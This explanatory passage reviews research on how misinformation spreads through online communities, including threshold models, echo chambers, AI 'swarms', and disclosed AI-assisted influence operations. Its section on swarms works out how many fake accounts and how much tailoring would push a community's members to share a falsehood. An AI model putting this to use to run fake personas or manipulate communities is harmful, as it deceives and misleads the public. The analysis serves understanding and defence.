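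The community structure that spreads a falsehood fastest also depends on how much of the population it must reach. With 10% of accounts as seeds, complete separation was fastest for reaching 15% of the population, while a μ of 0.17 was fastest for reaching 99%. Similarly, complete separation produced the largest cascade within 500 steps, but μ = 0.17 did within 1,500. A random 1% of accounts reconsider at each step, so 500 steps give the average account about five chances to respond. A falsehood that is useful only briefly, such as a lie about polling hours on election day, may therefore gain more from close-knit communities than one that can circulate for months.

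### An echo chamber as a starting point

Törnberg built a model specifically for misinformation. It also starts with far fewer sharers, just one randomly chosen person and that person's neighbours. The population is 100 people with an average of eight ties each, and 20 of them form an echo chamber. The model creates the echo chamber by replacing a fraction of the ties between those 20 people and everyone else with ties inside the group. Törnberg calls this fraction network polarisation. A cascade counts as viral if more than half the population shares it, so it has to spread well beyond the echo chamber.

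At a threshold of 0.27, about 65% of cascades went viral in a random network, compared with more than 85% at the most favourable level of network polarisation, around 0.6. Polarisation began to help cascades spread at about 0.4, but the benefit fell quickly above 0.7, when too few ties to the outside were left. In successful cascades, the first few steps took place almost entirely inside the echo chamber, and most outsiders joined around the sixth or seventh step.

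Part of that improvement may come from how the model builds the echo chamber. When the model moves a tie inside, the tie connects two members instead of a member and an outsider, so members have more ties on average. At a polarisation of 0.6, the average member would have about 12 ties, compared with eight in the random network. Because the starter's neighbours all share from the beginning, the cascade would start with roughly 13 people instead of nine. A fairer test would hold the number of initial sharers constant.

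Törnberg also gave members of the echo chamber lower thresholds than outsiders, to represent a group already inclined to believe the story. Lower thresholds make cascades more likely on their own, so he compared the results with a population in which the same number of easily persuaded people were scattered at random. Separating the group from the rest of the network helped the story spread much more when the group's members were also the easily persuaded people. The more easily persuaded they were, the less separation was needed, because a few ties within the group were enough to persuade them and their other ties did more to spread the story if they connected the group to outsiders.

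Törnberg then repeated the simulation on networks based on retweets among politicians in several countries, treating each party as a possible echo chamber. Cascades were again most likely at a polarisation of about 0.55 to 0.6. These networks have hubs and several clusters, as real platforms do, but each has only 80 to 150 politicians, and the cascades were still simulated. He warns that other factors could outweigh the mechanism in real social media.

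### Fewer critics

The arguments so far assume that people share a falsehood only after seeing several others share it. Even without that assumption, a close-knit community can help a falsehood spread by keeping it away from people who would object.

*A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024) models users who can share an article, ignore it or publicly dislike it. Users gain when others reshare what they posted and lose when others dislike it. They also gain from calling out articles they think are misleading. They know an article's political message and how reliable it looks, but not whether it is true, so they judge its truth partly by whether it fits what they already believe.

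Suppose half of all articles are truthful and always support the correct side, while the other half are misleading and support either side at random. A reader who was already 75% sure that the right-wing side is correct should give a right-wing article a 60% chance of being truthful. A reader who was only 25% sure should give it about a 33% chance. Both are reasoning correctly, but the first has reason to share the article and the second has reason to dislike it.

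When two groups of readers share a mixed network, people deciding whether to share an article have to worry about how the other group will react. Separating the groups removes that worry, which makes people more willing to share, but it also limits how many people the article can reach. Acemoglu and colleagues call these the discipline effect and the circulation effect. They prove that separation increases engagement with articles of sufficiently low reliability, because the loss of discipline matters more, and reduces engagement with sufficiently reliable ones, because the loss of circulation matters more.

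Political polarisation and divisive content strengthen the first result. More extreme beliefs increase engagement when an unreliable article circulates in a highly separated network, but reduce it when articles are reliable and the network is well mixed.

This claim differs from the one in the threshold models because the falsehood does not have to leave its community. In one of the paper's examples, engagement is highest when an article is shown to the right-leaning half of the population, which includes everyone who might welcome it, and hidden from the rest. Whether this contains the falsehood or helps it spread depends on whether reach is measured across the whole population or only within that half.

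### Sharing to persuade

Polarised beliefs can also favour falsehoods when communities play no part. In *A game-theoretic model of misinformation spread on social networks*, Hsu, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2025) assume that people share news to persuade their followers to adopt their own position. Each person weighs a small fixed cost of sharing against the persuasion they expect to achieve. The news starts with a small fraction of users and spreads like an infection, without needing reinforcement from several neighbours.

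Less credible news can then produce a larger cascade than fully credible news if the network's connectivity is above a certain threshold. Greater polarisation lowers that threshold. *Systems scientists find clues to why false news snowballs on social media*, an MIT News account of an earlier version of the work, explains part of the reason. People with extreme views have the most to gain from changing others' views, so a polarised network has many people willing to share a doubtful story.

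According to the earlier account, diverse views also make it less likely that doubtful news will outrun the truth. In the 2025 paper, however, diversity within each political side can raise or lower the connectivity limit, depending on how much diversity and polarisation already exist.

Connectivity here means how many ties people have, and polarisation means how far apart their beliefs are. Neither measures how close-knit a community is, so the model supports this section's position only indirectly. Hsu's doctoral thesis, *Misinformation, Persuasion, and News Media on Social Networks*, offers a possible link because it also models how people choose between two opposed news outlets. In that model, extremists choose the outlet that agrees with them, while centrists choose the one that doesn't. If people choose their online company in the same way, like-minded communities would contain many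 extremists, who are the most eager to persuade.

The results depend heavily on the assumed motive for sharing. Jadbabaie acknowledged to MIT News that people may share for other reasons and that different assumptions lead to different results.

### Rumour-sharing groups on Twitter

*Rumor Propagation is Amplified by Echo Chambers in Social Media* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2020) traced 125 political rumours on Twitter through about 289,000 tweets and retweets by 176,000 users. Cascades that involved members of what the paper calls rumour echo chambers were larger, deeper and faster than the others. Of the cascades without any members, 91.7% were a single tweet. Members tended to join cascades early and attract more retweets than non-members.

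The rumours also travelled outwards. Of the retweets that echo chamber members received, 44% came from non-members, 31% from members of the same group and 24% from members of other groups.

But an echo chamber in this study is a group of users who helped spread at least two of the same rumours, whether or not they had any ties to one another. This definition also picks out people who are keen to spread rumours, so it is not surprising that rumours did well when they were involved. Size alone could produce some of the pattern, because a cascade with hundreds of participants is more likely to include an echo chamber member than a single tweet is. The data are consistent with incubation, but they can't show that close-knit ties caused the larger cascades.

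### How strong separation limits the damage

Defenders of the containment view can accept nearly all of this and still argue that communities contain falsehoods when bridges are scarce. In the two-community model, a story that everybody in one community shares cannot enter the other if μ is too low. Törnberg's echo chambers also stop helping falsehoods spread once they lose most of their outside ties. A community therefore helps a falsehood reach everyone else only if it is close-knit enough for the falsehood to catch on and has enough outside ties to pass it on.

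This reply is stronger when people are reluctant to share. Nematzadeh and colleagues repeated their 2014 analysis with different thresholds for sharing and found the same pattern up to a threshold of about 0.5. Above that, strong community structure could still help a story with many seeds spread throughout the community where it started, but the story did not spread beyond that community.

Having many communities also makes it harder for a story to spread beyond the one where it starts. In a population of 160 equal communities with a μ of 0.25 and bridges spread evenly, any one community would supply only about 0.16% of an outsider's neighbours. Even if everyone in that community shared a story, the average outsider with 20 ties would have a 3% chance of knowing any of them. In the 2018 chapter, a story starting in one community likewise needs a lower threshold to go global when there are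 more communities. But real bridges are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and a community with many ties to one neighbouring group could still spread the story to that group.

Real networks can be very divided. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* includes a Twitter network of 81,306 accounts, whose modularity was 86% of the highest value possible for its 70 communities, so bridges between communities were 14% as common as chance would produce. In the paper's two-community simulations, stories spread through both communities when bridges were between 26% and 48% as common as chance would produce. The comparison is rough, because that range depends on the threshold and the number of communities, and the algorithm that drew the community borders was designed to find the most divided arrangement it could. Still, it suggests that some platforms may be closer to the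 level of division that keeps stories inside a community than to the level that best helps them grow there and then spread.

In the two-community model, half the population still comes to believe a falsehood that is contained in one community. The falsehood stays contained only while the seeds are few or concentrated in one place. When the same researchers scattered enough seeds across the whole Twitter network, the story spread throughout it, even at the highest modularity they tested.

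## The case that AI-generated content gets past community boundaries

The blocking-cluster theorem guarantees a community's protection only if all the seeds are outside it, its members' thresholds stay fixed and their neighbours are real people. AI-run accounts could break all three conditions if, as Schroeder and colleagues argue, they could enter communities, adapt to the way each one talks and create a false impression that its members already agree.

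### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions. The agents keep lasting identities and memories. They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and people's responses. They operate with minimal human oversight, and they can work across several platforms.

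Older botnets meet few of these conditions. They repeat the same messages on rigid schedules to push a story up a platform's rankings, and detection tools look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Variety among accounts could help a swarm evade those tools. It also matters for complex contagion, because ten accounts with different histories and wording can pass for ten independent sources.

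*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which has the same lead author, makes the definition measurable. It drops the condition about several platforms and treats the remaining properties as matters of degree. It sets out four levels of AI involvement. At the first, people use a language model to write, translate or vary their posts. At the second, they direct a set of accounts with distinct made-up personalities. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper calls speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Neither a flood of AI-written posts nor a set of fake accounts that merely repost central messages on a schedule counts as a swarm.

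The theorem applies equally whether software or a person runs an account. Someone using a language model to manage 20 false identities could get a story into a community just as an autonomous swarm could. Autonomy mainly affects how many communities one operator has the resources to enter.

### Which claims are documented

Schroeder and colleagues say they separate documented trends from projections, and their evidence for AI-assisted propaganda is fairly solid. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In laboratory studies, language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes a state-backed campaign that published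 more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

None of these examples involves AI agents joining a community and winning its members' trust. Schroeder and colleagues discuss this mostly in terms of what swarms "could" or "may" do, such as test millions of message variants, stay in a community long enough to change its language and identity, or create the appearance of agreement across political divides. They call the resulting harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank, moderate and make money from content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

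Schroeder and colleagues claim that agents can win followers in vulnerable communities, citing the published version of the simulations by Lou and colleagues. But Lou and colleagues choose in advance how readily people in the simulations follow the fake accounts. The model can therefore show how much damage the accounts do once they have followers, but not whether they would get any.

Schroeder and colleagues also describe two opposing uses of swarms. An operator could spread one story through many separate groups so that it seems to have majority support, or tell each group a different story to keep the groups apart. The second use does not require content to spread from one group to another, so a map of the ties between them would be little help in assessing the risk.

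### Lowering the threshold

Tailoring a story to a community may lower the threshold, q, at which its members share it. In Easley and Kleinberg's 17-person network, raising the payoff from sharing, a, from 3 to 4 lowered q from 2/5 to 1/3, which was enough to remove every blocking cluster.

Other communities would be harder to open this way. A cluster of density ρ stops blocking once q is no higher than 1 − ρ. Because q = b/(a + b), where b is the payoff from keeping quiet alongside a quiet neighbour, this is the same as requiring that

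a/b ≥ ρ/(1 − ρ)

With b = 2, a has to reach 4 when the density is 2/3, 8 when it is 0.8 and 18 when it is 0.9. A slightly more appealing story can therefore get into a group that was only just blocking it, but a story would have to be several times as rewarding to get into a very inward-looking group. The tailoring also has to persuade enough of the group, since the rest can still form a blocking cluster after one persuadable member accepts the story.

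Fluent text alone may not lower anyone's threshold. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* points out that a model can write grammatical sentences in a language without being persuasive in a particular political and cultural setting. Models perform unevenly across African languages, and factual or cultural mistakes can expose a false identity. The shortage of data behind this uneven performance also weakens automated moderation and fact-checking in those languages, so a community that is hard to imitate may also be hard to protect.

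### Placing a seed inside

An operator can get someone inside the cluster to share the story from the start, without changing anyone's threshold. This does not always restart a stalled cascade. In the 17-person network, person 12 or 13 could restart it, but person 11 or 14 could not.

This is because a new seed gives each of its neighbours just one more sharing neighbour. Once a cascade has stalled, everyone who isn't sharing is below their threshold, so a single seed can restart it only if one of the seed's neighbours is exactly one sharer short. In the same network, seeding any one of persons 1, 2 and 3 would restart the cascade. Person 2 already has one sharer among three neighbours, so seeding person 1 or 3 is enough to make person 2 share. If person 2 is the seed, persons 1 and 3 each see at least half of their neighbours sharing.

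The group member who is easiest to reach from outside can be the wrong one to recruit. In the eight-person network, recruiting Fay was enough to bring in the whole second group, whereas recruiting Eli, the only member of that group with a friend outside it, would bring in nobody else.

Being central does not guarantee success either. In another of Easley and Kleinberg's examples, where thresholds are unequal, a centrally placed seed would have persuaded nobody without one neighbour whose threshold was extremely low. An operator therefore needs to know a lot about the group or have enough seeds that their exact positions don't matter. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to help with both, because agents could map networks at scale and one operator could run thousands of accounts. They also suggest that swarms might work from the edges of a network, where mobilisation often begins, instead of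 from its centre.

A seed can also be a real person. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* predicts that mixed operations will come first, in which influencers, activists or apparently ordinary users choose AI-written material and post it under their own names. These people already have friends in the community, so they do not need to gain acceptance there.

### Adding fake neighbours

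A threshold is a fraction of a person's neighbours, so an operator can also raise the fraction who share by adding neighbours who do. This reference's own calculation of how many are needed extends Easley and Kleinberg's rule.

Take a cluster of density ρ and the member with the smallest share of ties inside it. This person has d real neighbours, of whom ρd are inside the cluster and quiet. Suppose that all (1 − ρ)d neighbours outside are already sharing the story. The operator adds s fake neighbours who also share it, which makes (1 − ρ)d + s sharers among d + s neighbours. The member shares when

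[(1 − ρ)d + s] / (d + s) ≥ q

Multiplying both sides by d + s and collecting the terms in s gives

s ≥ d(q − 1 + ρ) / (1 − q)

With 20 real neighbours, a density of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.4, the right-hand side is 6.7, so it takes seven fake neighbours to reach the threshold. The member then sees 11 sharers among 27 neighbours, or 41%. At a threshold of 0.3, three fake neighbours are enough. The table gives the number of fake neighbours needed for other combinations of density and threshold, again with 20 real neighbours.

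| Threshold (q) | Density 0.7 | Density 0.8 | Density 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The zero means that the group was not blocking the story even before any fake neighbours were added. Fake neighbours are less effective under a fraction rule than under a rule requiring a fixed number of sharers, because each one also adds to the total number of neighbours. If the member needed a fixed eight sharers, four fake ones would have been enough instead of seven.

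These figures also depend on everyone the member knows outside the community already sharing the story. If none of them are, the operator needs 14 fake neighbours at a threshold of 0.4 and nine at a threshold of 0.3.

Each member who shares the story makes the next one easier to win over, although one convert is not enough to bring in a whole community. Suppose all the members know one another, and each has 16 friends inside the group and four outside, all four of whom share the story. At a threshold of 0.4, the first member needs seven fake friends, the second five, the third four and the fourth two. Everyone else then sees eight sharers among 20 real friends and joins in without any fake ones. The operator has to win 18 friendships in total, but seven accounts could supply them all because members can have the same fake friends. If tailoring has also lowered the threshold to 0.3, five friendships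 and three accounts are enough. Tailored content and fake friends are therefore much more effective together than the separate calculations suggest.

When people are hard to persuade, even a large swarm has limited reach. Under the limit Morris proved for thresholds above 1/2 and two-way ties, a thousand fake accounts with 50 real friends each could win over at most 50,000 people on their own. Small swarms may have no effect. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that 5 or 20 coordinated agents among 200 simulated people had no detectable effect, while 40 did.

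### Will people accept the accounts?

The seven fake neighbours in the calculation are accounts that the member has already accepted, and the operator might have to try many more than seven to get that many accepted.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested acceptance of an AI account in an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Some participants had an AI account in their network that gave them accurate, personally tailored information about political claims. Over three rounds, 70.2% of them followed it at least once. This is below the 87.5% expected from random choice, because participants had to follow three of the six accounts they saw in each round.

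The stronger evidence is that 54.4% of the people who followed the account did so in all three rounds, although some may just have left their earlier choices in place. Afterwards, 51% of participants in the AI condition said they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% in the human-only condition. People evidently did not shun the account, but it is much easier for a fake account to be chosen from among six strangers in an experiment than to join a circle of friends.

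### Will people discount them?

People may accept an account and still give its posts less weight than a friend's. If each fake neighbour counts half as much as a real one, the operator in the main example needs 14 fake neighbours instead of 7.

There is some evidence that people discount accounts they know to be automated. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users, some from an account that looked human and some from one that identified itself as a bot. The experiment produced 2,442 observations, including some from a comparison group that received no award. Recipients were more likely to reply to the apparently human account. Neither account's awards made people more active than the comparison group, and people the bot told they had won their award in a lottery posted less over the next 12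 hours. This last result is tentative because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them.

The researchers owned both accounts, so the apparently human one was a kind of fake user. It got friendly replies but did not make people post more. Oda and colleagues caution that people who resist something as simple as an award may not resist accounts that can hold a conversation.

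The discount also seems to depend on recognising the AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents into groups of 24 and had them describe an abstract shape to random partners over 40 rounds. When agents made up one-eighth to one-half of the group, people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI. This reluctance reversed when agents made up three-quarters of the group, although each of those groups included only six people. In the calculation above, seven of the 27 neighbours are fake, or about a quarter, which is within the range where people were still reluctant.

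Despite their reluctance, once agents made up a third of the group, people's descriptions moved towards the agents' more than the reverse. People were also more willing to adopt a description that was close to what the rest of the group was using. If that holds for falsehoods, fake accounts that make a claim look normal could offset some of the suspicion they attract. But describing a shape carries little emotional or political weight, and pairing was random, so there were no communities to protect anyone.

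People may discount accounts less when they seem more human. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that people generally feel less pressure to conform to machines than to other people, but that the pressure can grow when robots look or behave more like humans. It also cites studies in which several AI personas influenced the behaviour of participants whose identities they shared. Swarm accounts would try to pass for members of the community, so studies of openly labelled bots probably overstate how much people would discount them.

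Suspicion can also harm real users. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may mistake them for bots, or falsely accuse them of being bots to discredit them.

### Will people withdraw to vetted groups?

People can also move their conversations to smaller groups that check who joins. Schroeder and colleagues say this is already happening and may limit some of the harm. In the main example, if a member drops all four outside friends and keeps the 16 inside the group, winning that member over takes 11 fake friends instead of seven. Vetting should also make each one harder to place.

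However, the smaller circle is slightly easier to win over from within. If no outsiders share the story, a member with 20 friends needs eight of them to share it first, while a member with 16 needs seven. Schroeder and colleagues add that private groups expose people to fewer opposing views and leave moderation to private individuals, who may enforce rules unevenly.

Platforms could do some of the vetting by asking users to prove that they are human. Schroeder and colleagues see promise in stronger identity checks but don't expect them to solve the problem. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. The researchers suggest letting verified people post anonymously and verifying them again from time to time, because their accounts can be hijacked. Such checks would make it harder to plant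 fake members in a group, but they would not stop a real member from posting text written by a language model.

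## The case that demand and feed ranking matter more than community structure

In the containment and incubation views, a falsehood's spread depends mainly on who has ties to whom, and in the swarm scenario, an operator gains a lot by working around those ties. There are two separate arguments against giving ties this much weight. One is that people's demand for falsehoods limits how many they consume, so making falsehoods cheaper to produce adds little to consumption. The other is that platforms now fill feeds with posts from strangers, so a map of who follows whom no longer shows what people see. The two arguments can conflict, because demand would limit consumption less if feeds pushed falsehoods on people who never wanted them.

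### Why cheaper falsehoods might add little

A larger supply of falsehoods raises consumption only if falsehoods are scarce or if people want more than they can find. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that neither is true. Falsehoods already cost little to make and rarely sit behind paywalls, yet they often go unnoticed, and the average internet user consumes very few of them. A small, very active minority consumes most of them. Its members have no special access to falsehoods, but they tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they look for falsehoods. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

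Attention is another limit, because a falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it and people can look at only so much in a day. Simon and colleagues don't expect AI to make people want more falsehoods or to give them more time to read.

They apply similar reasoning to quality. They argue that misleading content is so rare compared with reliable content that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance in its favor. If somebody reads 100 reliable stories and two false ones in a month, and AI doubles the number of false ones but changes nothing else, false stories would still make up less than 4% of the total. But this standard is lenient, since a lie about polling hours can do damage even when reliable stories outnumber it.

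Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, divide the fear of a flood of AI-generated disinformation into three premises: AI helps liars more than it helps reliable sources, the liars' output reaches people and holds their attention, and it then persuades them. They grant the first for the sake of argument and call the second the main bottleneck. A model can write a personal message for every voter, but the sender still has to pay for advertising or compete for space in a crowded feed. Better fakes may not help much either, because a real photograph with a false caption is good enough for people who want a story that supports their side. Simon and Altay conclude that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI in the 2024 elections.

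A threshold model represents demand as a person's threshold for sharing. Some people would never share a given falsehood no matter how many friends did, and others would share it on sight. Social ties make little difference to whether either group shares it. Community structure matters for the people in between, so the demand argument is strongest if there are few of them.

The evidence for this argument comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate. Simon and colleagues' 2023 essay deals with cheaply produced content, and they set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could befriend people at scale and then feed them falsehoods.

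AI-made disinformation can also change which falsehoods people consume without changing how much falsehood they consume. For example, readers might drop an old rumour about a candidate for an AI-made one whose story the operator has chosen. Simon and colleagues think the particular content matters less than the broad narrative it supports. That is plausible for a rumour about a politician's character, but less so for a false polling date.

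### Who saw Russia's 2016 campaign

The best exposure data predate modern language models. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users at several points around the 2016 election and collected the posts in their timelines. They found that 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian content, and 10% accounted for 98% of exposures. Because 1% of the sample is only about 15 people, the exact 70% figure is uncertain, but exposure was clearly concentrated among a small share of users.

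In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If exposure was as uneven in that month as over the whole period, the top 1% averaged about 280 Russian posts a day, while the bottom 90% averaged one every 11 days. That rate is far too low to supply the repeated exposure that a complex contagion needs.

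Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Since the campaign favoured Donald Trump, it mostly reached people who already supported him. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They counted posts that appeared in a timeline, which people may have scrolled past.

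The demand argument would predict this pattern, but community structure could also have produced it. Most exposure came from ordinary accounts that people followed and that retweeted the Russian posts, rather than from following the Russian accounts directly. These retweets accounted for 75–80% of exposures by election day. Demand may explain why those accounts retweeted the posts, but the follower network determined whose timelines the posts appeared in. The containment view would also predict that a falsehood circulates heavily among strong partisans and hardly at all elsewhere.

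### What AI-assisted operations have achieved

AI has since made such campaigns cheaper to run. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* cites a January 2023 prediction by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford that language models would bring in more propagandists and lead to more outsourcing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two examples of such outsourcing, one company in France and one in Turkey that used its Claude models to run influence operations as a commercial service.

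Reach has not kept up with output. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no engagement from real people. It rates operations on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content travels beyond the operation's own accounts. The table shows five of the operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | Known output or size | Main channels | Category |
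|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| Fake local newsrooms run from France | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Its own sites and more than 300 X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts | X and a fake news site | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
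| Pro-Russian content in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | An FM radio station, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |

The French-run network published in about 20 languages but found almost no audience, while the operation with the highest rating had a radio station. Across all its cases, Anthropic found that genuine reach was widest where state media distributed the material. This fits Simon and Altay's claim that reaching people is the bottleneck.

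OpenAI's disclosures show a similar pattern. Newstop Africa, a news brand created by one operation, had 172 followers on its main X account in August 2025, and OpenAI found no post there with more than four retweets. It did better on TikTok, where one video drew 63,300 views. In June 2026, OpenAI described a China-linked campaign against American data centres that tried to exploit real local worries about energy prices, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. A related set of accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put that effort in Category One, the lowest on the scale.

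A recent Russian campaign in Latin America, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026), did much better. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators used AI for little of their public work. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. They also ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

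The operators used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Other successes are harder to check. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, describes operatives using the chatbot to update their bosses, and they had reason to exaggerate in those updates. An Iranian operation in the same disclosure placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven fake journalists. Its AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

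These disclosures probably understate what AI can do for propagandists. AI companies often catch an operation while it is still producing material, before it has had time to reach an audience. They also cannot see operations that use other companies' models or run a model on their own computers. A low rating can also reflect missing evidence. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the videos.

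Another of Anthropic's cases comes close to the possibility that Simon and colleagues set aside. Operators whom Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist. They then used it to impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. The accounts sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 people, a tiny audience, but the headline seemed to come from somebody they knew.

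DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it unresolved whether any of this changes opinions, even though AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda. Changing opinions may not be the aim. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, describe Russian operations as trying mostly to change what people talk about. They interview two Clemson University researchers who tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. This complicates the demand argument, which depends on demand existing before supply, because people don't search for a particular invented scandal until someone has invented it.

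### Feeds full of strangers

The second argument is about how posts reach people. In the network models, people see only what their neighbours share. That was never quite true of social media, and it has become much less true as platforms have turned to recommending posts from accounts that users do not follow.

In 2023, Twitter (now X) said that accounts users didn't follow supplied about half the posts in its main feed, on average. In April 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that AI recommendations supplied about 30% of the posts in Facebook's feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram. TikTok built its main feed around recommendations from the start. In a 2025 antitrust ruling, a US federal judge found that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. The judge's figures are not directly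 comparable with the others, because the remaining time includes posts from celebrities and pages that people chose to follow.

If one exposure is enough to make people share a story, recommendations make bridges unnecessary. Eli could see Ana's post without knowing Dev or anyone else in Ana's group. Having few bridges between communities would then no longer slow a simple contagion.

A complex contagion still needs several sources, but a feed can supply those too. In the earlier calculation, the community member with 20 friends had to accept seven fake ones before sharing the story. If strangers' posts count as much as friends' posts, a feed could have the same effect by showing the member seven strangers' posts, and the member wouldn't have to accept any of them as friends.

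Feeds also show people who posted a story but not strangers who saw it and didn't post it, so users who judge the story's popularity from their feeds may overestimate it.

Ranking can also protect a community. If the feed hides posts from the same member's friends outside the community, twice as many strangers must share the story to have that effect. A platform can therefore let a story into a community or keep it out without changing any ties between users.

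Some falsehoods now reach people without a social feed. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could matter more when little other information exists, as is the case with a newly invented accusation. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour may be trying to check it, so they can receive a falsehood without wanting one.

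### How AI-made falsehoods spread on X

Field data from X offer a partial test of both arguments. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. Each post had a Community Note, a correction written by users that X displays if people with differing views rate it as helpful. Based on the notes, a language model classified 6,024 posts, or 7.33%, as containing AI-generated material.

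On average, the AI posts received 40% more impressions, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. Some of the gap arose because the AI posts were more likely to include pictures or videos and differed in topic and tone. After the researchers accounted for these differences and for features of the accounts, the AI posts still received 12% more impressions, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes.

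The AI posts drew more impressions on average than the other posts, even though they came from accounts with fewer followers (an average of 596,041 compared with 881,884). Both follower averages are large, and a few enormous accounts may be raising them, so it would be wrong to picture unknown users going viral. The complete set of posts drew more than 168 billion impressions, which works out at roughly 2.8 million per AI post and 2 million per other post, or nearly five impressions per follower for the AI posts and just over two for the rest.

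This supports the claim that follower counts are a poor guide to exposure, but it does not show that recommendations made the difference, because impressions also come from reposts and repeat views. The results for verified accounts give a further hint that ranking affects exposure. After accounting for other features, their posts received more impressions but fewer likes and reposts, and Drolsbach and colleagues suggest that X's algorithm may have favoured them. If so, the platform was showing people posts they were less eager to pass on.

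The evidence on demand is mixed. The language model rated 77% of the AI posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others. Less believable posts also tended to attract more likes and impressions. The AI posts were more often about entertainment (19%, compared with 10% of the others) and less often about politics or health. These figures fit the view that people share falsehoods for reasons other than how convincing they look. But if AI generation made no difference, it is hard to explain why AI-made falsehoods would outperform the rest.

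The comparison does not show whether the AI posts increased the total amount of falsehood people saw or only took attention from other falsehoods. It also leaves out AI posts that nobody noticed, since a post needs some attention before users write a note and others rate it. The typical AI-made falsehood may still get almost no attention, as the demand argument predicts, while the few that get noticed spread unusually well.

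*The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) found that AI-made media became more common on the platform between December 2022 and September 2023. The first spike came in March 2023, after a new version of the image generator Midjourney was released. Better tools seem to have increased the amount in circulation, but most of it was non-political images.

### AI-made falsehoods in Britain

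British fact-checkers are more worried. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* (2026) examines 112 items generated or altered by AI, including videos, audio, images and false chatbot statements. People in the UK saw these items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The report rates 94 of them (83.9%) as substantively false or misleading and the other 18 as only narrowly inaccurate.

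Full Fact then asked whether each item could cause or contribute to specific harms, such as vigilante violence, financial loss through scams, or damage to health. It judged that 46 items (41.1%) had substantive potential to do so, while 66 had little or none. It also counts repeated exposure to similar claims as a route to harm. The demand argument tends to leave this route out because it focuses on what each new falsehood adds.

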